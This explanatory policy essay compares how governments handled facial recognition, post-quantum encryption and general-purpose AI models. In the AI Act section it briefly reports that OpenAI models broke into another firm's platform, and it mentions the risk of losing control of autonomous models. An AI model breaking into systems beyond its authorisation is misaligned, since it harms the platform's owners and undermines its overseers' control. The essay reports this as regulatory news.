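The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the Illinois Act, and a court rejected the company's claim that free speech protected its business, as the ACLU of Illinois reported. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private buyers nationwide. It kept its police customers outside Illinois. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million, but Clearview has no office in Europe and disputes those countries' authority over it. The Illinois law worked better against Clearview than the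 much broader European privacy rules because the company had American assets and customers to lose.

### City bans and wrongful arrests

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The police had stopped testing the software two years earlier, so the ban changed little for them. It was also sloppily written. It made city employees' iPhones, which unlock by face, illegal, and the city had to amend it that December. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had since asked outside agencies to run at least five searches for them, though the department said none had succeeded. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 and partly reversed the ban in 2022 when violent crime rose.

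Detroit police made the best-known mistake in January 2020, when they arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Software had compared a poor still from the shop's camera with other photographs, including old driving-licence pictures, and ranked Williams ninth among the likely matches. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a photo line-up. The line-up was not an independent check, because the software selects faces that resemble the thief's, so a witness who compares them will tend to see a match too.

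Detroit's police chief said that year that the software on its own would name the wrong person about 96 per cent of the time. This is consistent with a 0.2 per cent failure rate in the laboratory, because the police were searching with poor images for people who might not be in the database. The public tests measured how well the software could work, so legislators learned little from them about how officers were using it.

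The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after false matches by January 2025, and *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that the ACLU filed two more lawsuits over such arrests in 2026, in Maryland and Florida. These cases are few beside the many searches American police run, but some probably never come to light because police often don't tell defendants that software produced the lead. Police have also used the software to identify dangerous people quickly, including the man who shot five people at a newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland, in 2018 and refused to give his name.

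A rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest would have kept nearly all of that benefit. Detroit accepted one only in 2024, when it settled with Williams for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people or put them in a line-up based on a match alone. Legislators had nothing to learn by waiting to pass such a rule, since police already treated anonymous tips in much the same way. By the end of 2024, about fifteen states had limited police use of facial recognition in some form, and the rest had wasted time they could easily have used.

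In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition software to police for a year and said it hoped Congress would use the pause to write rules. Congress did not, and Amazon extended the pause indefinitely.

### Britain from Bridges to a promised law

British police took up live facial recognition, which uses cameras to scan everyone who walks past and alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, first tried it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, and South Wales Police followed in 2017. The systems were bad at first but are now much better.

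| Use | Alerts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Wales Police, football final in Cardiff, 2017 | 2,470 | 2,297 wrong (93 per cent) |
| Metropolitan Police trials, 2018–19, studied by University of Essex researchers | 42 | 8 confirmed correct |
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 2,077 | 10 wrong (0.5 per cent) |

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued after South Wales Police cameras scanned him while he was Christmas shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. He lost in 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020. The Court of Appeal held that the force's rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force had assessed the privacy risks inadequately and had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges rejected the argument that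 the scanning was a disproportionate intrusion on Bridges. Police could therefore write better policies and continue scanning, which they did.

The government left facial recognition to police guidance for more than five years. It opened a consultation on a dedicated law on 4 December 2025 and published its reply on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) concedes that the existing requirements are spread across a "vast patchwork". It promises independent testing for bias, a binding code of practice and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. A separate code would cover shops and other businesses.

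On 17 November William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but found gaps in it. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog will have enough money. Ministers had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament, but they had already paid £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

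The government learned something from part of the delay. A law drafted in 2017 might have banned a system because 93 per cent of its alerts were wrong, and that problem has mostly gone. But the appeal judges asked who may go on a watchlist and where the cameras may be placed. Better software doesn't answer either question, and Parliament could have answered both in 2021.

The strongest case for police use comes from London. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 after scanning about 3.1 million faces, or roughly one arrest for every 3,300 faces. Cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. The Home Office says crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent against the previous year. The arrests are good evidence, since officers might not have found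 those people otherwise. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence, because the Home Office gives no figure for similar areas without cameras. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. The software may have identified the other 79 correctly, so an accuracy test cannot settle whether police should have the power to stop people like them.

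Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved Black people. Ten is too few to prove much, but tests of a different system also showed more errors for Black people. British forces also search the Police National Database with photographs from old investigations, and in December 2025 the Home Office published tests of that software. At a setting that police used, it returned false matches in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The Guardian reported that police leaders had raised the minimum score in 2024 to reduce the bias, then reversed the change within weeks because forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. NIST had reported the general problem in 2019, but by 2024 the forces depended on leads from the biased setting. The Home Office says a replacement without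 bias will be available from 2027.

### The European Union's ban with exceptions

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has forbidden police to use live facial recognition to identify people in public places, except for three purposes. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism. They may also look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

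Even then, the practice stays illegal in a member state until that state passes its own law allowing it. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency police can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours and delete the results if refused. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is Clearview's method.

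The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to remove the exceptions to its ban on live searches, but national governments insisted on keeping them. Unlike British law, the compromise specifies which purposes are serious enough to justify a live search. It restricts searches of recorded footage much less, treating them as high-risk but allowing them with authorisation. Police may therefore avoid the ban by waiting a few hours before searching. In March 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Digital rights groups said this broke the Act, though defenders of the Hungarian law could argue that the searches were not live.

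### Immigration enforcement and Congress

The United States has no federal law specifically governing police use of facial recognition. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a directive in 2023 that required testing for bias, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) quotes the department's policy that a match may not be the "sole basis" for enforcement. A department can cancel its own rules as easily as it adopts them. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* cites WIRED reporting that DHS dismantled central privacy reviews and removed department-wide limits before approving a face-scanning phone app called Mobile Fortify.

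Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a face-scanning app on people in the street to search government records. They had used it 100,000 times by February 2026. People cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have used it while detaining American protesters as well as suspected unauthorised immigrants. ICE also signed a contract with Clearview in September 2025.

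That month DHS launched a similar app for local police who make immigration arrests on its behalf. About 1,300 police agencies take part in the programme, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). Clare Garvie of New York University told NPR that ICE had detained people whom the technology wrongly identified, and that it was unclear whether officers needed a reason to stop someone before scanning them. The department replied that its methods are constitutional and respect privacy. In June its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that the department had used facial recognition on protesters and had recognised some of the same people in both Oregon and New Jersey.

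Facial recognition gets better at recording who attends protests as its error rates fall, so the improvement NIST measured makes this misuse easier. State laws offer little help because states generally cannot regulate federal agents. When Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026, they relied on the Constitution and federal administrative law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*.

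Members of Congress first proposed a moratorium on federal use of facial recognition in June 2020 (*Feds would be banned from using facial recognition under new bill*, 2020). Five Democrats reintroduced it on 25 September 2026. Agencies would need explicit permission from Congress for any biometric surveillance system (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). The bill would also make some federal grants depend on states passing matching bans. A narrower bill from February 2026 would bar only the immigration agencies from using the technology and, according to *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026), make them delete the data they hold. Another would confine ICE's Mobile Fortify app to border crossings and airports (404 Media, *New Legislation Would Rein In ICE’s Facial Recognition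 App*). Only Democrats sponsored the three bills, and any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in January 2027.

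## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

The US government began work on a defence against quantum computers before anyone had built one that could break widely used encryption, whereas most legislatures considered rules for facial recognition only after police had adopted it. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which follow the laws of quantum physics, and it could solve a few kinds of mathematical problem far faster than any ordinary computer. Much of the encryption that protects online traffic depends on two of those problems being hard to solve. The government searched carefully for replacement encryption methods, but it has been much slower to install them.

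### What Shor's algorithm would break

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, even if strangers are listening. Each user has two linked keys, one that anyone may see and one that the user keeps private. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) explains that the same technique produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A phone checks such a signature before it installs a software update.

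RSA, one of the most common public-key systems, works because two prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. The usual version, RSA-2048, uses a product 617 digits long, and no ordinary computer can find its two factors in any useful time. The other common systems rely on a different hard problem involving elliptic curves.

In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can divide the successive powers of a number such as 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Half that length is 2, and the remainder for 7² is 4. The numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Larger numbers usually need one more easy calculation at the end.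 The hard part is finding the length of the pattern, which takes an ordinary computer impossibly long for a 617-digit number. A quantum computer can process many powers at once and make the wrong lengths cancel out.

Shor's result was the demonstration in this case, although it existed only on paper. The danger also begins well before any mass rollout, because one hostile government could break the encryption with a single sufficiently powerful quantum computer.

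Spies can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and decrypt it years later, once they have a quantum computer. OMB lists some obstacles, including the cost of storage and the difficulty of telling which data is worth keeping when even sports scores are encrypted, but concludes that these would only slow a capable adversary. Replacing digital signatures is less urgent because, as GuidePoint Security's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* points out, a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery.

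### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the timing problem to one line. Let $x$ be the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ the years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and $z$ the years until a capable quantum computer exists. If

$$x + y > z,$$

it is already too late to protect everything.

Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to new encryption takes 8, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is 15 years away. Anything sent after year 5 must stay secret past year 15, when the computer arrives. The old encryption stays in use until year 8, so data sent between years 5 and 8 would be exposed. To protect all of it, the government would have to finish migrating by year 5, so it should have started 3 years ago.

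### NIST's competition

NIST, the agency that tests facial recognition software, held a workshop on the problem in April 2015. In December 2016 it invited cryptographers worldwide to submit algorithms that neither quantum nor ordinary computers could break. It received 82 and accepted 69. It published these so that other experts could try to break them, then narrowed them to 26 in January 2019 and to seven finalists and eight alternates in July 2020. In July 2022 it chose four to standardise.

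Researchers broke two candidates that year, both of which had survived for more than four years. In February a researcher at IBM broke the weakest version of Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. In July NIST kept another candidate, SIKE, for further study, and within weeks two researchers in Belgium recovered its secret keys in about an hour on a single processor core. They relied partly on a theorem from 1997, so the attack could have been found at any point in the competition. Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) treats the SIKE break as evidence that the process worked. Entrust sells encryption products, but it is right. If NIST had picked its winners in 2020, it could easily have standardised Rainbow, and every organisation that adopted it would have had to migrate twice.

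NIST published three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions where certain points are very hard to find without a secret. SLH-DSA uses different mathematics, but its signatures are much longer, so it serves mainly as a fallback.

The government began planning the competition 21 years after Shor's paper, and the competition took almost eight years. Most of the wait before planning is defensible, because cryptographers introduced the type of lattice problem behind ML-KEM only in 2005, and a competition in 2000 would have had much weaker candidates. A start around 2010 might have been feasible, and the extra years would be useful now.

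### Attacks on the replacements

Researchers are still testing the new algorithms, now with help from AI. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its researchers had used the model Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack roughly halves HAWK's security in bits. Doubling the key sizes would repair the scheme but reduce the efficiency that was its main attraction. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the flaw did no harm.

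Anthropic's next result, on 30 November, was a quantum attack on the lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. As the lattices get larger in a particular way, the number of operations it needs grows much more slowly than experts had expected. A panel of cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). At the sizes in use, it needs far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks, but the panel expects others to improve it soon. The panel recommends continuing the migration, since a quantum computer could break RSA with far less effort, and building systems in which engineers can quickly swap one algorithm for another.

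Engineers call the last point cryptographic agility, and it matches Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes cheap to correct.

The panel also encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker must break both. Common hybrids pair ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve scheme. In June, the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) had criticised the case for using ML-KEM alone. The pairing helps if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, but it wouldn't help against a quantum attack on lattices, because Shor's algorithm would already have broken the elliptic-curve scheme. Protection against that requires two post-quantum schemes based on different mathematics. In 2025 NIST picked HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM, but federal guidance in June 2026 still listed it as a possible future standard.

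### The slow migration

In May 2022 President Biden set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to post-quantum cryptography. OMB told agencies that November to list where they used vulnerable encryption. A month later the *Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act* became law. In it, Congress found that adversaries might steal encrypted data and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. OMB estimated in 2024 that migrating the priority systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The figure excludes national security systems, and OMB called it a rough order-of-magnitude estimate because agencies were still compiling their inventories.

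OMB also promised detailed guidance within a year of the first standards, by August 2025. A draft existed by that July, according to Washington Technology's *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (2026), but the final version came out on 24 June 2026, ten months late. Part of the problem was that nobody was clearly in charge of the national effort, as GAO found in November 2024, according to The Quantum Insider's *GAO Warns of Quantum Threat to U.S. Cybersecurity* (2024).

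GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) examined whether 24 agencies had made a full inventory, identified the money they needed and tested the new algorithms. None had done all three. Only one had fully completed any of them, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026), and most inventories left out some of the agency's most important systems. Officials blamed a lack of cryptography experts and automated tools, and one department had more than four million devices to check. The audit ended in September 2025, so agencies may have improved since.

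The missing inventories are the clearest waste of time. Agencies couldn't know which algorithms to buy until NIST chose them, but they could have found out where they were using the old ones at any time after 2016.

*Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 22 June, set firmer dates. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) followed two days later.

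| What must change | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New purchases for national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Key agreement in the most sensitive civilian systems | 31 December 2030 |
| Signatures in the same systems | 31 December 2031 |
| Federal contractors (rule not yet final) | 31 December 2030 |
| Remaining civilian systems | 2035 |

The order moves the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 only for the most sensitive systems, though some news reports left out that limit. NIST's transition plan, Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026), pushes the rest in the same direction. It deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026), so their use will still be allowed for a while, but at the user's own risk.

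Mosca's inequality shows why a 2030 deadline is safer than the 2035 target. GAO cites experts who expect a code-breaking quantum computer in 10 to 20 years, or between about 2036 and 2046. Data that an agency sends at the end of 2030 and must protect for ten years is safe only if no such computer exists before the end of 2040. Under the 2035 target, none could exist before the end of 2045, almost the last year in the experts' range. If one arrived at the end of 2036, even the 2030 deadline would leave such data exposed if it was sent from 2027 through 2030.

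### How far away the computer is

Published estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break encryption have shrunk quickly. They count physical qubits, the actual devices, which make so many errors that many must be combined into one reliable unit. In 2021, Gidney and Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million, according to *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). Craig Gidney, who works at Google, cut this to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025). Three more estimates followed in 2026: *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, and Londe's *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*.

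| Estimate | Target | Type of qubit | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million |
| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | Under 1 million |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting | Under 500,000 |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral atoms | 26,000 |
| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting "cat" | 23,000 |

The rows assume different hardware, so the fall from 20 million to 23,000 exaggerates the progress. Cat qubits are designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error, and Londe's figure assumes that this error never happens. If it happened about once an hour in each qubit, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Alice & Bob, a French company that builds cat qubits, presents the result as its own in *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026) and has an interest in a low number. Ivezic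 objects in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (2026) that Gidney's estimate assumes a chip with no defective qubits.

Sceptics have a stronger argument in that quantum computers have so far factored only tiny numbers. The largest number factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), while ordinary computers factored an 896-bit number in September 2026. On this view, better algorithms have reduced the size of the quantum computer needed to break encryption but have not brought anyone much closer to building it. FedScoop also says there is a low chance of a code-breaking machine as early as the 2030s.

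The factoring record of 21 is less reassuring than it seems, because the public might see little progress until shortly before RSA is broken. Useful factoring depends on correcting errors, and once a machine can do this well, engineers could factor much larger numbers mainly by adding more of the same hardware. No one knows how much foreign governments would reveal about their own machines, either.

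Sceptics have a good case against rushing to replace all encryption. Data that loses its value within days needs no protection against a computer that is ten years away, and hasty engineers make mistakes. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised most users to take a "measured approach". The case is much weaker against protecting diplomatic or medical records, or against listing where encryption is used and making algorithms easy to replace. Those last two steps would also help if an ordinary computer broke an encryption scheme. FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes experts who consider the ability to change encryption the main point of the migration.

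Many institutions are planning for the early arrival of quantum computers that can break current encryption. Google aims to finish its migration to quantum-resistant encryption in 2029. *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) follows deadlines in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep setting earlier ones.

### Why the standards went better than the migration

Shor's algorithm was an unusually precise warning because officials could tell from it which systems would fail. OMB's 2026 memo lists the main ones on a single page. New York's councillors, by contrast, had to guess how many Uber cars would be too many. NIST was already responsible for federal encryption standards, so nobody had to create an agency or argue about its powers. Its staff could start eleven years before the White House set the 2030 deadline for the most sensitive systems.

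The work also met little opposition. No large industry profited from keeping RSA the way Uber profited from unlimited cars, and the 2022 Act had sponsors from both parties. Technology companies wanted a standard because one firm's browser has to exchange keys with another firm's server. They adopted it quickly; a few companies control most browsers and can update them automatically. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that post-quantum key agreement protected more than half of the human traffic it handled.

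Federal agencies have a lot of older equipment. Some of it has encryption built into the hardware, and replacing those machines accounts for a significant part of the $7.1 billion. Each agency has to find the money in its own budget for a benefit nobody will notice, since victims of stored data theft may not learn of it for decades. The 2026 order requires every agency to name an official responsible for the migration, but only Congress can pay for it.

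## General-purpose language models from GPT-2 to the EU AI Act

Officials could tell from Shor's algorithm which encryption would fail, but early language models were a much vaguer warning. A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, and one model can then draft a contract, translate it or write software. Regulators usually write rules for products with a known purpose, but these models have thousands of uses. The EU was already debating an AI bill when most people first used a language model, so lawmakers had to add rules for such models halfway through.

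### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible prose. The company held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one on 5 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In the February announcement, OpenAI suggested that governments measure the progress of AI more systematically and monitor the spread of the technology.

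GPT-3, released in May 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. It could often do a new task when given a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. Customers used it through an online service that had a waiting list until November 2021. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. It was free and needed no technical skill. OpenAI's chief executive reported a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Within a year Microsoft and Google had built similar models into their search engines and office software.

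Mass rollout therefore came in 2023. GPT-2 demonstrated convincing machine-written text, but GPT-3 is the better starting point for this case because it showed one model serving many purposes, which existing rules handled badly. The lead time was about two and a half years from GPT-3, or almost four from GPT-2.

A strict law in 2019 would probably have been a mistake, since the harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not appear that year. Testing the models would have cost less and been useful however the technology developed. No government had a team dedicated to this until Britain created one in 2023, four years after OpenAI's suggestion.

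### A bill that sorted AI by use

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal was modelled on product-safety law, in which a manufacturer's duties depend on what the product is for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set heavy requirements for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit and exam marking. It also required companies to disclose when people were talking to a machine, but placed no new requirements on most other AI.

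Sorting by use has advantages, because people already know what unfair hiring looks like, and a rule against it still makes sense when the software changes. But GPT-3 had no single intended use. If a small company had built a CV-sorting tool on it, that company would have carried all the legal duties, even though only OpenAI could inspect the training data. This gap was visible when the Commission published its proposal, eleven months after GPT-3 appeared, though few European companies were building on the model yet.

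National governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT's release. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where ministers negotiate laws, suggested exempting general-purpose systems unless somebody put them to a regulated use. France proposed the opposite the next spring. The ministers' common position extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission. The Council's *Timeline* dates that position to 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The ministers were right to address general-purpose systems, but they still treated a language model mainly as a possible part of a high-risk product.

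The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for separate duties on the companies that build the underlying models. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were start-ups that hoped to compete with American companies. After three days of talks, negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 that put light duties on every general-purpose model and heavier ones on the most advanced.

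### What model developers must do

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of model providers. Every provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and give businesses that build on its model enough information to understand the model's limits. It must also adopt a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers that release a model openly and for free can skip most of the documentation, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

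The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with similar impact. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives the examples of making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and of people losing control of an autonomous model. Providers must test these models, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open models get no exemption at this level, because a developer can do little once other people have downloaded a model and removed its safeguards.

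### The computing threshold

Regulators cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet, but a company knows in advance roughly how much computing a training run will need. The Act therefore uses computing, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), as an early sign of capability.

| Computation | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| More than $10^{23}$ operations in training, for a model that generates language, images or video | Usually counts as a general-purpose model |
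| More than a third of the original model's training computation, spent on modifying it | Whoever modified it takes on duties for the changes |
| More than $10^{25}$ operations in training | Regulators presume systemic risk |

OpenAI put GPT-3's training at about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which would make it a general-purpose model but is only about one-thirtieth of the systemic-risk threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) places GPT-4 and similar models above the threshold. The Commission estimated in 2025 that a training run large enough to cross it cost tens of millions of euros, so only a small group of companies face the heavier duties.

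A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that much computation, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

Caputo objects that the threshold assumes companies improve models mainly by making the first stage of training bigger. That assumption was weakening as the rules arrived, because companies had begun to get better results by letting models reason for longer before answering. The objection is only partly right, since the Act's preamble counts all the computing that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and making artificial training data. Training a model to reason therefore counts, but computing spent while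 answering users does not. Caputo's other complaint, that the Act regulates "models" when the danger may come from the systems and agents that companies build around them, is harder to answer.

Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. Developers learn to reach the same ability with less computing, so some dangerous models will fall below it, while larger training runs push ordinary ones above it. The Act lets the Commission change the figure without a new statute and requires it to do so when necessary, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives $10^{25}$.

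### What took effect and what slipped

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. A code of practice explaining how to comply was due by 2 May 2025 but came out in July, weeks before the duties began. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reported that Google and OpenAI agreed to sign the code, while Meta refused, saying the rules stifle innovation.

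The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that week (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, had complained that the EU learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI models had broken into another firm's platform in July.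 He urged the office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The older part of the law, on high-risk uses, has fared worse. In November 2025 the European Commission warned that practical problems could jeopardise key provisions and proposed amendments. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers separated these from a larger package to meet the August 2026 deadline. They met it with six days to spare.

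| Provision | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The amendments left the duties on general-purpose models in place and banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had given the Commission a contact point.

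The high-risk rules will begin to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them in its first draft. The rules on models began to apply twenty months after the political deal. The high-risk rules are taking longer mostly because they need standards bodies, 27 sets of national officials and many thousands of companies to be ready at the same time, whereas a single office in Brussels can supervise a few model developers.

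### China's rules on services

China was the only one of these governments with binding rules on machine-written text ready when ChatGPT became popular. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published draft rules on "deep synthesis" in January 2022, covering fake video and voices as well as text and chatbots. The final version took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers had to verify users' identities and label content that might mislead the public.

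The agency published a second draft, on generative AI, in April 2023, and the final measures took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must respect "core socialist values" and use lawfully obtained training data. Those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to everyone at the end of August.

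The April draft had required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which nobody could do with text from the internet. The final measures require companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. The consultation therefore improved the rules somewhat, despite its short timetable.

China moved quickly because its regulator could issue rules without a legislature and already ran a register of algorithms that it could extend. Officials also aimed to control public speech, which they had years of practice doing. China's speed is therefore little evidence of how quickly a government could write good rules on, for example, help with making weapons, which the EU's systemic-risk tier tries to cover. It does show how much an existing system helps. By contrast, China has not enacted its broader AI law, which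 has circulated in draft since 2023.

### The United States and California

President Biden responded almost as fast, with an executive order on 30 October 2023. It used a Cold War law on defence production to require companies to report training runs of more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and to share their safety test results. The government also set up an institute within NIST, the standards agency, to evaluate advanced models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The reporting duty ended because Congress had passed no law on the subject, though the institute continued under a new name.

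In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

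This was the opposite of the complaint about the EU's first draft, which covered uses but not models. Both criticisms are fair, since a capable model can do harm in a setting that no regulator listed, and a weak one can do harm in a hospital. The final law regulates both models and uses, which is one reason it is so long.

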